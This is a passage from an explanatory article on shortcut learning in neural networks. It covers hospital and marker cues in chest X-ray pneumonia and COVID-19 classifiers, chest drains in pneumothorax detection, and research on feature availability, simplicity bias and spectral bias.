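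Zech's blog post *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* gives some direct evidence about markers. It examines networks trained on NIH images to detect disease. In the heatmap for one X-ray with pneumonia, the network put negative weight on suspicious parts of the right lung and its largest positive weights on the lower edges of the picture. In another, it gave some positive weight to the word "PORTABLE" and to the side markers. These are a few chosen examples, and heatmaps show only roughly what drives a prediction. All the images came from one hospital, so the markers could have indicated only the scanner or the ward.

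The results suggest that the network learned more than a little about pneumonia. It ranked patients much better than chance within each hospital and in Indiana, where the hospital rule gives an AUC of 0.5. It must have used something in those images that correlates with pneumonia, although portable scanners could also account for part of that.

### Changing how common pneumonia is

The best evidence that pneumonia networks used the hospital as a cue comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues varied how strongly the hospital was associated with pneumonia. They assembled five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two large hospitals. Pneumonia made up 5% of every cohort, but they changed how the cases were divided between the hospitals. They trained a network on each cohort. The third column of this table gives the AUC of the hospital rule, assuming the internal test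 had the same mix as the training data.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Hospital rule | Network, internal test | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.758 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.711 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.5 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.711 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.758 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The internal AUC rose as the pneumonia cases became more concentrated in one hospital system, whichever one it was. Sicker patients at Mount Sinai can't explain this, because the AUC also rose when nearly all the cases came from NIH. The network had evidently learned to score one hospital's images higher, recognizing them by the metal token or by other traces.

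The decline in Indiana is less certain. All four networks trained on unequal cohorts scored lower there than the one trained on the balanced cohort, but the intervals are wide because there were only 39 cases. The interval was 0.552 to 0.730 for the most skewed Mount Sinai cohort and 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced one. The reported significance tests compare each network's internal score with its own external score. They don't compare external scores between networks.

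It is also unclear why using the hospital should lower the AUC in Indiana. If the network had shifted every Indiana image's score by the same amount because of its hospital, the ranking of patients, and therefore the AUC, would not have changed. The network may have treated some Indiana images as more like Mount Sinai's and others as more like NIH's, which would add errors unrelated to disease. Or it may have learned less about pneumonia itself, because the most skewed cohorts had only about ten pneumonia cases from one of the hospitals and so gave it less varied examples of the disease. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

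### How much predictivity explains

In Waterbirds, and in Puli and colleagues' lists of numbers, the intended feature predicted the label better than the cue did, yet the trained classifier relied on the cue. In the X-rays, the cue was probably the better predictor. Predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The nearest available measure of how well the jointly trained network read the lungs is its AUC among patients at the same hospital, which was at most 0.805. Even that may overstate how well it read the lungs, because differences between scanners and departments also provide clues within a hospital.

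The comparison isn't exact, because the hospital rule's score counts pairs of images from different hospitals and the other scores don't. On the pooled images, the network trained only at Mount Sinai scored 0.862, matching the hospital rule. But the general point holds, because the network was far from perfect at reading the lungs and knowing the hospital added a lot of information.

A statistically optimal classifier would have used the hospital an X-ray came from. The odds of pneumonia were 0.342 to 0.658 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 to 0.988 at NIH, a ratio of about 43. If lungs that looked a certain way had a 50% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai, lungs that looked the same would have only about a 2% chance at NIH. The hospital changes the probability of pneumonia in the same way that a pasture makes a brown shape in fog more likely to be a cow.

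Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, build this idea into a general account of shortcuts. They argue that ordinary training matches a network's average score in each group to how common the disease is in that group. When the groups differ only because of how someone assembled the data, the network becomes overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other. To move a probability r from a group with prevalence π to a common prevalence π*, they multiply its odds by a fixed factor:

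new odds = r/(1 − r) × [π*/(1 − π*)] ÷ [π/(1 − π)]

This correction assumes that the disease looks the same in both groups.

How well the hospital predicted pneumonia may explain much of the network's behavior, even if the network had no preference for easy cues. Zech and colleagues' data don't show that the network relied on the hospital more than its predictive value justified, so the case is weak evidence for theories of why a network would choose a worse cue over a better one.

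### COVID-19 and a direct test of the markers

During the pandemic, many researchers created a more extreme version of the same problem by taking COVID-19 X-rays from one collection and X-rays without COVID-19 from another, so any difference between the collections matched the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reconstructed such a dataset, using 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites and negative ones from the NIH collection. Their networks did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half their performance on images from Spanish hospitals.

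They then tested the side markers directly by swapping them between one image with COVID-19 and one without. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size, and very few changed the output as much. The pneumonia story lacks such a test, which shows a disease classifier responding to a marker, at least for the pair of images tested.

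Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they usually appeared in the positive collection, also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues ruled out some other explanations for the drop in performance at new hospitals. Simpler networks showed the same drop, as did networks tested only on COVID-19 images in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

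They also tried a less extreme dataset, with both kinds of image from one Spanish region. One kind came from a single hospital and the other from several, and they were from different periods. Performance again fell sharply on images from outside the dataset. How researchers assemble a dataset can affect which cues it contains. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that sharpness and contrast distinguished the classes in COVIDx, an early dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals, though those three may contain other cues.

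Some cues worked in both of DeGrave and colleagues' datasets. Their networks could identify a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, in images from both new and familiar hospitals. If either cue correlates with COVID-19 in both places, a network that relies on it will still do well on an external test. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease. The networks lost half of that performance in new hospitals, which supports part of the conclusion, but the researchers did not measure how much of the remaining half came from cues like sex and beam direction.

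### Chest drains and portable scanners

Geirhos and colleagues identify shortcuts by their failure on external tests, but some medical shortcuts pass those tests too. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, so many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show patients who have already been treated. Since doctors everywhere use drains, a classifier that detects them could do well at hospitals outside its training data. But as Zech and colleagues point out, it might miss a pneumothorax in an emergency department, where the patient has no drain yet.

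*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that classifiers did worse on two large public collections when the test excluded images with drains. To measure the effect of drains under controlled conditions, Kina and Petersen selected 2,307 training X-rays so that 75% of patients with a pneumothorax had a drain and 75% of the others had none. They tested a DenseNet-121 on images that followed this pattern and on images that broke it.

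The network's AUC was 0.995 on the matching images and 0.23 on the mismatched ones. An AUC below 0.5 means the network usually ranked patients the wrong way round, giving a higher score to someone with a drain and no pneumothorax than to someone with an untreated pneumothorax, who needs help most. The test used only 100 images, and Kina and Petersen had kept those in which software was most confident about the drain, so the cue was unusually clear.

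Rescaling the scores separately for patients with and without drains brought the AUC to 0.73 on both sets. The network had therefore learned something about the lungs, which became useful once the drain's influence was removed from the score. The method works only if a person or another program identifies which patients have drains.

These numbers also allow a rough check on whether the network relied too much on the drain. In the training data, for the same lungs, the odds of pneumothorax are nine times as high with a drain as without one. If the evidence from the lungs follows a bell curve and is only good enough for an AUC of 0.73, an optimal classifier would score about 0.99 on matching images and 0.12 on mismatched ones. Given how poorly the network read the lungs, it therefore relied on the drain no more than its training data justified. The drain may have caused the poor reading by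 making the lungs less necessary, but a network that Kina and Petersen trained with a penalty for encoding the drain read them no better, with AUCs of 0.69 and 0.68.

So a chest drain can be a shortcut even if it predicts pneumothorax at every hospital, provided that "external" data can come from a different stage of care as well as a different place. A ruler beside a mole is similar, because doctors are more likely to measure a mole that worries them. Physics World describes a skin-cancer network that relied on rulers.

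Designers can avoid some of this dependence. Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020), in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, first located the lungs, then classified the lung regions along with small patches likely to contain a pneumothorax. They report similar performance on X-rays with and without chest tubes.

Portable scanners are harder to classify under the definition. Doctors at any hospital order portable X-rays for patients who are too ill to get out of bed, and these patients are more likely to have pneumonia. A network that raises its score for portable images could therefore be right more often at a new hospital, and on the patients for whom doctors would use it. But the doctor who ordered the scan already knows how ill the patient is and wants to learn about the lungs.

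A useful test for this cue is to compare patients only within the group of portable scans, where the scanner type is the same for everyone and can't help rank them. The within-hospital scores work the same way, by holding the hospital constant. Whether the scanner type counts as a shortcut depends on the task. It could help a program decide which images a radiologist should see first, but it adds nothing to a second opinion on whether a particular bedridden patient has pneumonia.

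Even that test needs care, because portable scans also contain cues to which department took them. At Mount Sinai, pneumonia appeared in 41.1% of portable X-rays from inpatient wards and 32.8% of those from the emergency department. A network that Zech and colleagues trained to distinguish these two sources identified the correct one for all 6,254 test images. They later found that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency department's images with light and dark reversed.

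### Whether current models still use the hospital

Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, confirmed that networks can identify the source of an X-ray. They trained a network to tell four large public collections apart, and its accuracy was nearly perfect. They used only images in which the beam passed from back to front, the usual view for patients who can stand, so a different mix of views can't explain the result. Networks have also predicted from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer, with 73% accuracy, according to ZME Science. Knees don't show what a person drinks, so the networks presumably relied on something else that differed between the two groups of patients.

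Rafferty and Rajan also trained disease classifiers of seven designs on each collection, and the classifiers performed much worse on the other three. As with Zech and colleagues' networks, reliance on the source is only one possible reason. Two radiologists who checked a sample of the labels often disagreed with them, and a classifier that has learned one collection's labelling errors will appear to fail on a collection with different errors.

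Many newer systems start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images. Developers often leave its weights fixed and train only a small classifier on its output. Kina and Petersen tried this with two medical models, MedImageInsight and MedSigLIP, on the X-rays with drains.

| Model | Drain matches label | Drain doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, all weights trained | 0.995 | 0.23 |
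| MedSigLIP, weights fixed | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| MedImageInsight, weights fixed | 0.90 | 0.64 |

Both did much better than the DenseNet on mismatched images, but the remaining gaps show that their classifiers still used the drain. After Kina and Petersen corrected the classifiers' scores for drains, the order reversed, with MedImageInsight reaching 0.73 on matching images and 0.89 on mismatched ones. The correction had probably gone too far, so that a drain lowered the score for pneumothorax.

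There is less evidence about whether foundation models use the hospital an X-ray came from to make predictions. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) compared 18 medical models and found that they agreed about as closely on a collection of X-rays released after all the models as on one that three of them had trained on. Their agreement therefore doesn't depend on having seen a particular hospital's images, but they could all still encode where an image came from. Researchers would need to repeat the engineered-prevalence experiment with classifiers built on these models to find out whether the classifiers use that information.

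## How easily a feature can be extracted from an image

Predictivity may explain much of a network's reliance on the hospital, but it can't explain why networks rely on the background in Waterbirds, where the bird predicts the label better. Hermann and colleagues attribute such cases to availability, which they define as whatever makes a model more likely to use a feature than a purely statistical account would predict. They expect features that are easier to extract from the input to be more available.

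This definition could make the explanation circular. If the only evidence that grass is available is that networks rely on it too much, then its availability can't explain why they do. To avoid this, researchers have to set or measure a feature's availability before training, then check whether it predicts which feature the network uses. Hermann and colleagues did so by generating data in which they controlled availability.

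### Two features in a list of numbers

Each of their examples starts with a label y (+1 or −1) and two hidden numbers, z_s for the potential shortcut and z_c for the intended feature:

z_s = μ_s · y + noise

z_c = μ_c · y + noise

The noise follows a standard bell curve, and the sign of either number is a guess at the label. A feature's predictivity is Φ(μ), the share of a standard bell curve that lies below μ. It is 90% when μ is 1.28 and 85% when μ is 1.04.

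The network never receives these two numbers directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers, x, which mixes them:

x = α_s · z_s · w_s + α_c · z_c · w_c

Here w_s and w_c are vectors of 100 random numbers, each vector scaled to length one, and α is the feature's amplification. Doubling α doubles the change the feature makes to the input. In a picture, amplification could mean a stronger signal, such as a brighter colour, or the same signal repeated in more pixels.

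The second way Hermann and colleagues change a feature's availability is nesting, which means passing the feature through several layers of a random nonlinear network before adding it to the mixture. Without nesting, a weighted sum of the 100 numbers is enough to recover the feature. With each added layer, the trained network has to undo another transformation.

Amplification adds no information about the label, so it makes no difference to a statistically optimal classifier. If the cue has a predictivity of 85% and the intended feature 90%, and the two noise terms have a correlation of 0.6, as in the main experiments, the optimal classifier gives the intended feature about two and a half times the weight of the cue, however much either is amplified. Hermann and colleagues score a classifier's reliance from −1 (its answers follow only the intended feature) to +1 (they follow only the cue).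 The shortcut bias is the network's score minus the optimal classifier's.

### When the more available feature wins

An eight-layer network was trained on 3,200 examples, and each experiment was repeated ten times. When two features each had a predictivity of 90%, the network relied more on the more amplified one. With enough amplification, it relied more on a less predictive cue than on the intended feature. In one example, the shortcut bias was 0.53.

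The network's design also affected the bias. When the cue had 85% predictivity and was amplified 64 times as much as the intended feature, bias increased as Hermann and colleagues added layers. Bias also depended on the nonlinear function that networks usually apply after each weighted sum, most commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A network without such functions is linear, because its layers combine into a single weighted sum however many there are. When the features were equally predictive and the cue was amplified 32 times as much, networks with nonlinear functions were more biased than linear ones. A single layer of ReLUs was enough to produce a bias.

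Nesting had a similar effect. Networks preferred the cue when both features were equally amplified but only the intended one was hidden behind extra layers.

The linear networks were close to optimal. This seems to contradict Puli and colleagues, who found that a plain weighted sum relied on the cue. The difference probably comes from the set-up. Hermann and colleagues' inputs contain only the two features, and their networks minimise the squared difference between score and label. Under that loss, amplifying a feature doesn't change the best weighted sum, since a smaller weight cancels out the larger input. Puli and colleagues used the logistic loss and included noise numbers in the inputs, which a classifier can use to memorise the examples where the cue is wrong. So nonlinearity can create a shortcut bias, but a linear classifier can acquire one too.

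### The neural tangent kernel

Hermann and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that nonlinearity causes the bias. It uses the neural tangent kernel, a formula for how similar two inputs are, which helps predict what a very wide network will learn. Training moves each weight in such a network only slightly, and the trained network behaves much like a simpler method that scores a new input by combining the labels of the training examples, giving more influence to those most similar to the new input. Two inputs count as similar if a small change in the weights that raises the score of one also raises the score of the other. The architecture fixes this similarity before training starts, so researchers can study the formula instead of the training process.

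For a linear network, the kernel of two inputs x and x′ is

k(x, x′) = |x| · |x′| · u

where |x| is the length of x and u is the cosine of the angle between the inputs. For a network with two layers and a ReLU, Hermann and colleagues use

k(x, x′) = |x| · |x′| · h(u), with h(u) = [u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²)] / π

They then rescale one feature slightly and calculate how much the pattern of predictions changes. If the network is more sensitive to rescaling the more amplified feature, they count it as biased towards that feature. In the linear network, rescaling multiplies every prediction by the same constant and leaves the pattern unchanged, so the sensitivity to both features is zero. In the ReLU network, the sensitivities ζ₁ and ζ₂ to features with amplifications a₁ and a₂ differ by

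|ζ₁| − |ζ₂| = 5670 · (a₁a₂μ₁μ₂)⁸ · (a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²) / (a₁²μ₁² + a₂²μ₂²)⁹

The difference is positive whenever a₁μ₁ is larger than a₂μ₂, so amplification can make up for lower predictivity. If the formula applied directly to the generated data, a cue with 85% predictivity would overtake an intended feature with 90% once it was amplified 1.24 times as much. A cue with 95% would need 1.41 times the amplification to overtake a feature with 99%.

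Those ratios only illustrate the formula, because the derivation assumes that the examples in each class lie very close together, but features that are right 85% or 90% of the time come from classes that overlap heavily. Hermann and colleagues also replaced h(u) with a simpler curve, 0.265 · (1 + u)², which is about 17% too low for inputs at right angles and 6% too high for inputs that point the same way.

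The predicted effect is also tiny. The formula gives the ninth derivative of the match between the old and new predictions, and the first eight derivatives are the same for both features. Under the same approximations, doubling one feature's amplification reduces the match by less than one part in a million. The theorem gives the direction of a ReLU network's bias, but it can't account for a bias of 0.53. Li and colleagues also point out the more general limitation that the neural tangent kernel treats a network's features as fixed. Real networks change their features during training, so the evidence for a large bias comes from the experiments.

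### Larger objects and smaller backgrounds

Hermann and colleagues repeated the test with pictures of a circle and a square in random positions. The circle's colour was the cue, and the square's colour was the intended feature. They varied the cue's availability by changing the circle's size. They took this idea from Wolff and Wolff, who had found that when a picture contained two objects with conflicting labels, networks tended to predict the label of the one that covered more pixels.

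The network was a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network. When both features were 90% predictive, its bias towards the circle grew with the circle's relative size. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network was biased towards the circle even if it was less predictive. A circle of that size covered only about 3% of the picture, so a cue can gain an advantage without filling the image.

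*A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) tested whether networks match objects by shape or by texture. When the objects were 20% of their original size, every model matched by shape at least 90% of the time. For the largest objects, the rate ranged from 60% to 100% across models. Smaller objects have less textured surface, so this result fits the idea that area matters, although one model relied more on shape as the objects grew.

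Hermann and colleagues then used Waterbirds, keeping the bird's predictivity at 99% while increasing the background's. As they did so, a ResNet-18 became much less accurate on birds with mismatched backgrounds, and its accuracy fell far more steeply than an optimal classifier's. This shows that the network relied too much on the background, but it would be circular to infer from this that the background was more available.

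A second set of experiments avoids this by directly changing the availability of the background. The researchers divided each picture into a grid of nine cells with the bird in the middle, then removed some of the surrounding cells. In other versions, they enlarged the bird, turned the background grey, filtered out its fine detail or covered it with noise. The network relied more on the bird in each case, and its accuracy on mismatched pictures rose when the background was smaller or had lost its colour. Heatmaps showed that a network trained on small birds focused mainly on the background, while one trained on larger birds focused on the birds.

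Changing the background also affected a network that had already been trained on ImageNet, with its weights kept fixed and only a new final layer trained. The earlier training seemed to make the network less dependent on the background.

Some of these changes affect more than the background's availability. Enlarging the bird also makes it easier to recognise. Noise and the loss of colour may make a lake harder to distinguish from a forest, which would make the background less predictive of the label. This is less of a problem when part of the background is removed, because a small patch of lake usually still looks like water. Together, the experiments give good evidence that a background's size affects how much a network uses it, and weaker evidence that its colour does.

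### Which features an untrained network already contains

Nobody sets the amplification of features in ordinary photographs, so researchers need another way to measure availability in advance. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, looked for it in untrained networks. Their weights are random, but their layers still turn each picture into a list of numbers. If a simple linear classifier can predict an object's colour from that list, the network already represents colour in a form that is easy to use.

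In one experiment, each picture showed one of ten shapes, with one of ten textures and one of ten colours. In two kinds of convolutional network, colour was the easiest to read before training, followed by shape and then texture. A linear classifier recovered colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer.

Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks on pictures in which two of the features each predicted the label perfectly. The feature that was easier to read before training was also easier to read afterwards. With colour and shape, the trained network represented colour more clearly, and with shape and texture, it represented shape more clearly. Training sometimes made the other feature harder to read than it had been in the untrained network, even though it predicted the label just as well.

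A similar pattern appeared when the easier feature was less predictive. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The first half contained a feature that a weighted sum could extract. The feature in the second half required combining several inputs nonlinearly, and it matched the label in 90% of examples. The network could favor the easy feature even when it was less predictive, for instance when it matched the label in only 80% of examples. Here too, the easy feature was more readable before training.

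These results answer the objection that the explanation is circular, at least for simple data, because the ranking comes from an untrained network. But the ranking depends on the images as well as the network. Other researchers have found that networks trained on ImageNet favor texture over shape, whereas Hermann and Lampinen's networks favored shape. The shapes in Hermann and Lampinen's images occupied a 128-by-128-pixel square, and other textures might have been easier to extract. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) adds that tests in which two features conflict can be misleading, since a network may rely heavily on one feature in ordinary images even if the other determines its answer when the two conflict.

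### Colour against shape, size and orientation

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, made four cues equally predictive. They used simple pictures of objects such as squares and ellipses on a black background. In the training set, an object's colour, shape, size and orientation each indicated which of three classes it belonged to, so a network could classify every picture correctly using any one of them. They then tested the network on pictures with every combination of the cues. A network that used only colour would choose the class indicated by colour every time, and the class indicated by each of the other cues a third of the time.

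In tests, a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all relied on colour far more than on size, shape or orientation. The fully connected network and the vision transformer used colour almost exclusively, while the convolutional network also made some use of size, then shape, then orientation. The results varied little over ten repetitions with different starting weights. When colour no longer predicted the label, the networks relied on size instead.

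One study estimated how hard colour, size, shape and orientation are to extract by training convolutional networks of different sizes and finding the smallest that could learn each cue with less than 1% error on the training set. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even a network with 273,000 weights could not fully learn orientation. The study's convolutional network also relied on the cues in this order, with colour first. However, the number of weights measures the complexity of the rule the network has to learn, not how strongly the cue appears in the input.

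Scimeca and colleagues also tested how stable each solution was. They trained each network to use one cue, randomly changed its weights and retrained it on the data in which all the cues indicated the same label. Networks that had used colour returned to it even after large changes, while those that had used other cues shifted towards colour as the changes grew.

Scimeca and colleagues found a less extreme preference in photographs of faces. When ethnicity, gender and age were equally predictive, the networks relied most on ethnicity and least on age. The researchers suggest the networks were using skin colour. None of the three features fully explained how the networks classified the training pictures, so the networks probably also used a cue the researchers had not labelled.

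### What a network learns first

Li and colleagues offer a reason why features such as colour have an advantage early in training. Their example is Colored MNIST, a version of a well-known collection of handwritten digits in which each digit is red or green. The network has to separate digits below five from digits of five and above, and the colour serves as the shortcut. The network learned the colour quickly at the start of training, and the digit became the dominant feature only later.

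According to their theory, a network first learns the features that explain most of the variance in the data. Switching a digit from red to green changes every pixel of the pen stroke. The two groups of digits differ much less consistently in shape. A 4 and a 9 can look almost the same but belong to different groups, while a 0 and a 1 look very different but belong to the same group.

Amplifying a feature increases the variance it contributes. In Hermann and colleagues' generated data, a feature amplified 64 times as much as an equally predictive one contributes 64², or 4,096, times as much variance. Hermann and Lampinen cite theoretical work by Saxe and colleagues, who found that linear networks learn the features with the most variance first.

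A network can learn a feature first and later rely on it less, as Li and colleagues' example shows. In Waterbirds, too, the background was most dominant when training stopped early. Availability can explain that early dominance, but not why the network still made so many errors on birds with mismatched backgrounds after it had fitted every training picture.

### Grass, metal tokens and single pixels

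Grass has most of the properties that made features available in these experiments. It often covers more of a photograph than the cow does, and its colour varies little across thousands of pixels. A network can calculate a picture's average greenness as a weighted sum of its pixel values, with no nonlinear step. A cow's body is harder to extract because its outline changes when the animal turns, lies down or stands partly behind a fence. If classifiers use grass because it is available, one trained on close-ups of cows should use it less, just as networks trained on larger birds relied less on the background. But Hermann and colleagues tested water and forest backgrounds, so applying their results to grass is an inference.

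A network that prefers larger features may still use the hospital rather than the lungs to predict pneumonia, because the small metal token is only one trace of the hospital in an X-ray. Zech and colleagues found that most regions of an X-ray could reveal its source. If one hospital's scanner makes the whole image slightly darker or sharper, the hospital is a highly available feature because every region repeats the same information, whereas pneumonia may appear as a faint patch in one lung.

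DeGrave and colleagues swapped markers between two X-rays and showed that even small ones can have a large effect on a network's output. A metal marker is bright and usually near the edge of the image, which may make it easy to extract despite its size.

Even a single pixel can become a shortcut. In *The contrasting roles of shape in human vision and convolutional neural networks*, Malhotra and Bowers added artificial cues to CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of ten kinds of object. In one version, one pixel out of 50,176 predicted the label, and the network relied on it instead of the object's shape. Malhotra, Evans and Bowers continued this work on predictive pixels in *Hiding a plane with a pixel* (2020).

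A single pixel has almost no footprint, so area can't be the only thing that makes a feature usable. The pixel's predictivity and lack of nesting may also have helped. Malhotra and Bowers found that the network used whichever feature gave the best predictions, which suggests that the pixel's predictivity outweighed its small size. If an informative pixel is always in the same place, a network can also read it without having to recognise anything, so it has no nesting. The token and the side markers are partly like this, though technicians don't place them in exactly the same spot each time.

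Cues can also be spread thinly over a whole picture. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes "unlearnable examples", which are training pictures with specially designed noise added. Networks trained on them do very badly on new pictures, and some researchers think the noise acts as a shortcut by providing easily learned textures.

A network may easily extract a feature that a person overlooks. In *Feature blindness* (2022), Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers taught people to classify unfamiliar objects. The participants focused on shape and overlooked many other features, even when those features predicted the category better. Engineers checking training images for shortcuts could miss a cue in the same way.

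## Simplicity bias and what "simple" means

A network may learn a shortcut because the feature is highly available, meaning it comes through strongly in the input, or because the rule for using it is simple. When several functions fit the training data, trained networks tend to settle on a simple one, a tendency called simplicity bias. Checking a photograph for green takes a simpler rule than recognising a cow from any angle, so a network with this bias will check for green.

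The simplicity-bias explanation of shortcuts assumes that networks favour simple functions and that the spurious cue gives the simpler rule. For the explanation to work, "simple" has to mean the same thing in both assumptions, and the preference has to be strong enough to outweigh the intended feature's better predictions. Researchers have called a rule simple when it has few linear pieces, when its output varies slowly, when random weights often produce it, or when it has a short description. These meanings overlap, but which of two rules is simpler can depend on the meaning used.

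### One cut or several

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary between the classes needs to reach the best possible accuracy from that feature alone.

Suppose each example contains a number that is positive for cows and negative for camels. One cut at zero separates the classes. Now suppose the number instead falls into one of five separate bands, which alternate between camel and cow. The number still determines the label, but separating the classes takes four cuts. Shah and colleagues call this kind of number a 5-slab feature.

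One experiment trained several kinds of network on examples made of 50 numbers, each of which predicted the label perfectly by itself. For one number, a single cut separated the two classes. The other 49 were 5-slabs, meaning that the classes alternated across five bands of values. After training, some of the numbers were shuffled between examples to break their link with the label. Shuffling all 49 slab features made no difference to the predictions, but shuffling the one-cut feature reduced accuracy to chance. A wide network behaved the same way with 249 slab features. Networks trained without the one-cut feature reached 100% accuracy using the slabs, so the slabs weren't too hard to learn.

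Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer. Its inputs were a one-cut feature, a 3-slab feature and random noise. After training, the weights on the one-cut feature were larger than those on the slab feature by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of inputs, and the slab weights stayed close to their random starting values. A likely reason is that one class has the value 0 on the slab feature and the other has −1 or +1. If −1 and +1 are equally common, both classes have the same average, so putting weight on the slab feature in a weighted sum does not move the class averages apart.

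In these experiments the simple feature predicted the label as well as the others did. To test whether networks would still rely on it if it were a worse predictor, Shah and colleagues made the one-cut feature uninformative in 10% of examples, so that it could give the right label only 95% of the time. The remaining features, all 7-slabs, were still perfect predictors. The networks scored about 95% on new data, and about 50% once the one-cut feature was shuffled. They had relied on the imperfect feature and ignored dozens of perfect ones, even after the researchers searched for better training settings. Their training accuracy was 98–99.9%, so they must have memorised many of the examples that the one-cut feature got wrong. A network trained on the hundred photographs could likewise learn a rule based on the ground and memorise a few exceptions.

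### A digit joined to a photograph

Shah and colleagues also tested image networks on pictures that placed a handwritten digit from MNIST above a small photograph from CIFAR-10. Every picture in one class paired a zero with a car, and every picture in the other paired a one with a truck, so a network could use either half to tell the classes apart.

Four standard image networks used the digit and ignored the photograph. Shuffling the photographs between classes did not change their scores, but shuffling the digits made the scores useless. Yet one of the networks, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained to distinguish the cars from the trucks without digits.

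This experiment doesn't isolate simplicity. The digits are white on black and take up half the image, so they are highly available as well as simple. They are also slightly better predictors than the photographs, at least for a network that learns to classify only 95.4% of the photographs correctly. The slab experiments are better evidence about simplicity, but they use artificial numbers. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that "feature" has no general, rigorous definition, which is why this work has relied on partly artificial datasets where the features are easy to define.

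Whether a network ignores the photograph also depends on how well the digit predicts the label. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, paired each digit with two kinds of photograph, such as 1 with cars and cats, so the digit only narrowed down the label. The photograph was enough to determine the label, so a network could have ignored the digits.

The trained network used both the digit and the photograph. When Du tested it on new combinations, it labeled 99.73% of pictures with the digit 1 either "car" or "cat". When the digit 1 came with a dog, it chose "cat" 99% of the time. It had evidently used the digit to narrow the choice to two labels, then used the photograph to choose between an animal and a vehicle. Its accuracy on the new combinations was only 49%, compared with 88% for a network trained on photographs alone, but it distinguished animals from vehicles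 97% of the time. When Du made the digit the label, the network depended almost entirely on the digit.

So a simple cue doesn't always prevent a network from learning the complex feature. In Du's data, the network needed the photograph to classify every training picture, and memorising the answers would have worked poorly in its place. In Shah and colleagues' noisy data, the simple feature was enough for all but about one example in twenty. Photographs of cows on grass are closer to Shah's data.

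### Rules whose output varies slowly

Counting straight pieces is practical for artificial numbers but not for photographs. A related measure is frequency, which is low if the network's score changes slowly as one picture gradually turns into another, and high if the score rises and falls many times. A slab feature requires a higher frequency than a one-cut feature because the label alternates from band to band.

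Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer ReLU network to reproduce the sum of ten waves of 5 to 50 cycles each. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as tall as the slowest. They called this preference spectral bias. Their analysis suggests that the error at frequency k shrinks at a rate of at most about k^(−Δ), where Δ is at least 1 and depends on the direction in which the input changes.

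Random changes to the trained network's weights erased the fast waves much sooner than the slow ones. This suggests that high-frequency functions need weights finely tuned to each other, and that few settings produce them.

*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) found spectral bias in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, as well as in those fitted to artificial curves. But changes to training that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions that were smoother, with lower frequencies, close to the examples of each class but had higher frequencies overall.

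The arrangement of the examples also affects how easily a network learns a pattern. Rahaman and colleagues placed data points along a flower-shaped curve and trained a network to learn a rapidly alternating pattern along it. The network learned the pattern more easily when the flower had more petals. A curve that swings in and out can cross the same slow variation many times, so a function that varies slowly across the page can vary quickly along the curve. Whether a rule has a high or low frequency therefore depends on how the images lie in the space of all possible pixel values, which is hard to determine for photographs of cows.

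### Coarse and fine detail in the image

In image research, "frequency" can also refer to patterns in the image itself. A photograph is a sum of patterns, from coarse ones such as gradual shading (low frequencies) to fine ones such as edges and texture (high frequencies). Spectral bias concerns the frequencies of the function that turns the image into a score.

A feature's size in the image does not determine how simple it is to compute. The single predictive pixel in Malhotra and Bowers's experiment is the finest detail an image can contain, but reading it takes only one weight. By contrast, a broad pattern of shading might indicate the label only through a complicated rule.

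In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied coarse patterns in images where fine texture matters more than the outline of an object, such as fabrics, ground surfaces and microscope slides of tissue. Networks based most of their decisions on a few of the coarsest patterns, although finer ones predicted the label better. Removing the coarsest patterns from both training and test images raised accuracy by up to 10% on data from the same source and by up to 40% on images altered by fog or similar effects.

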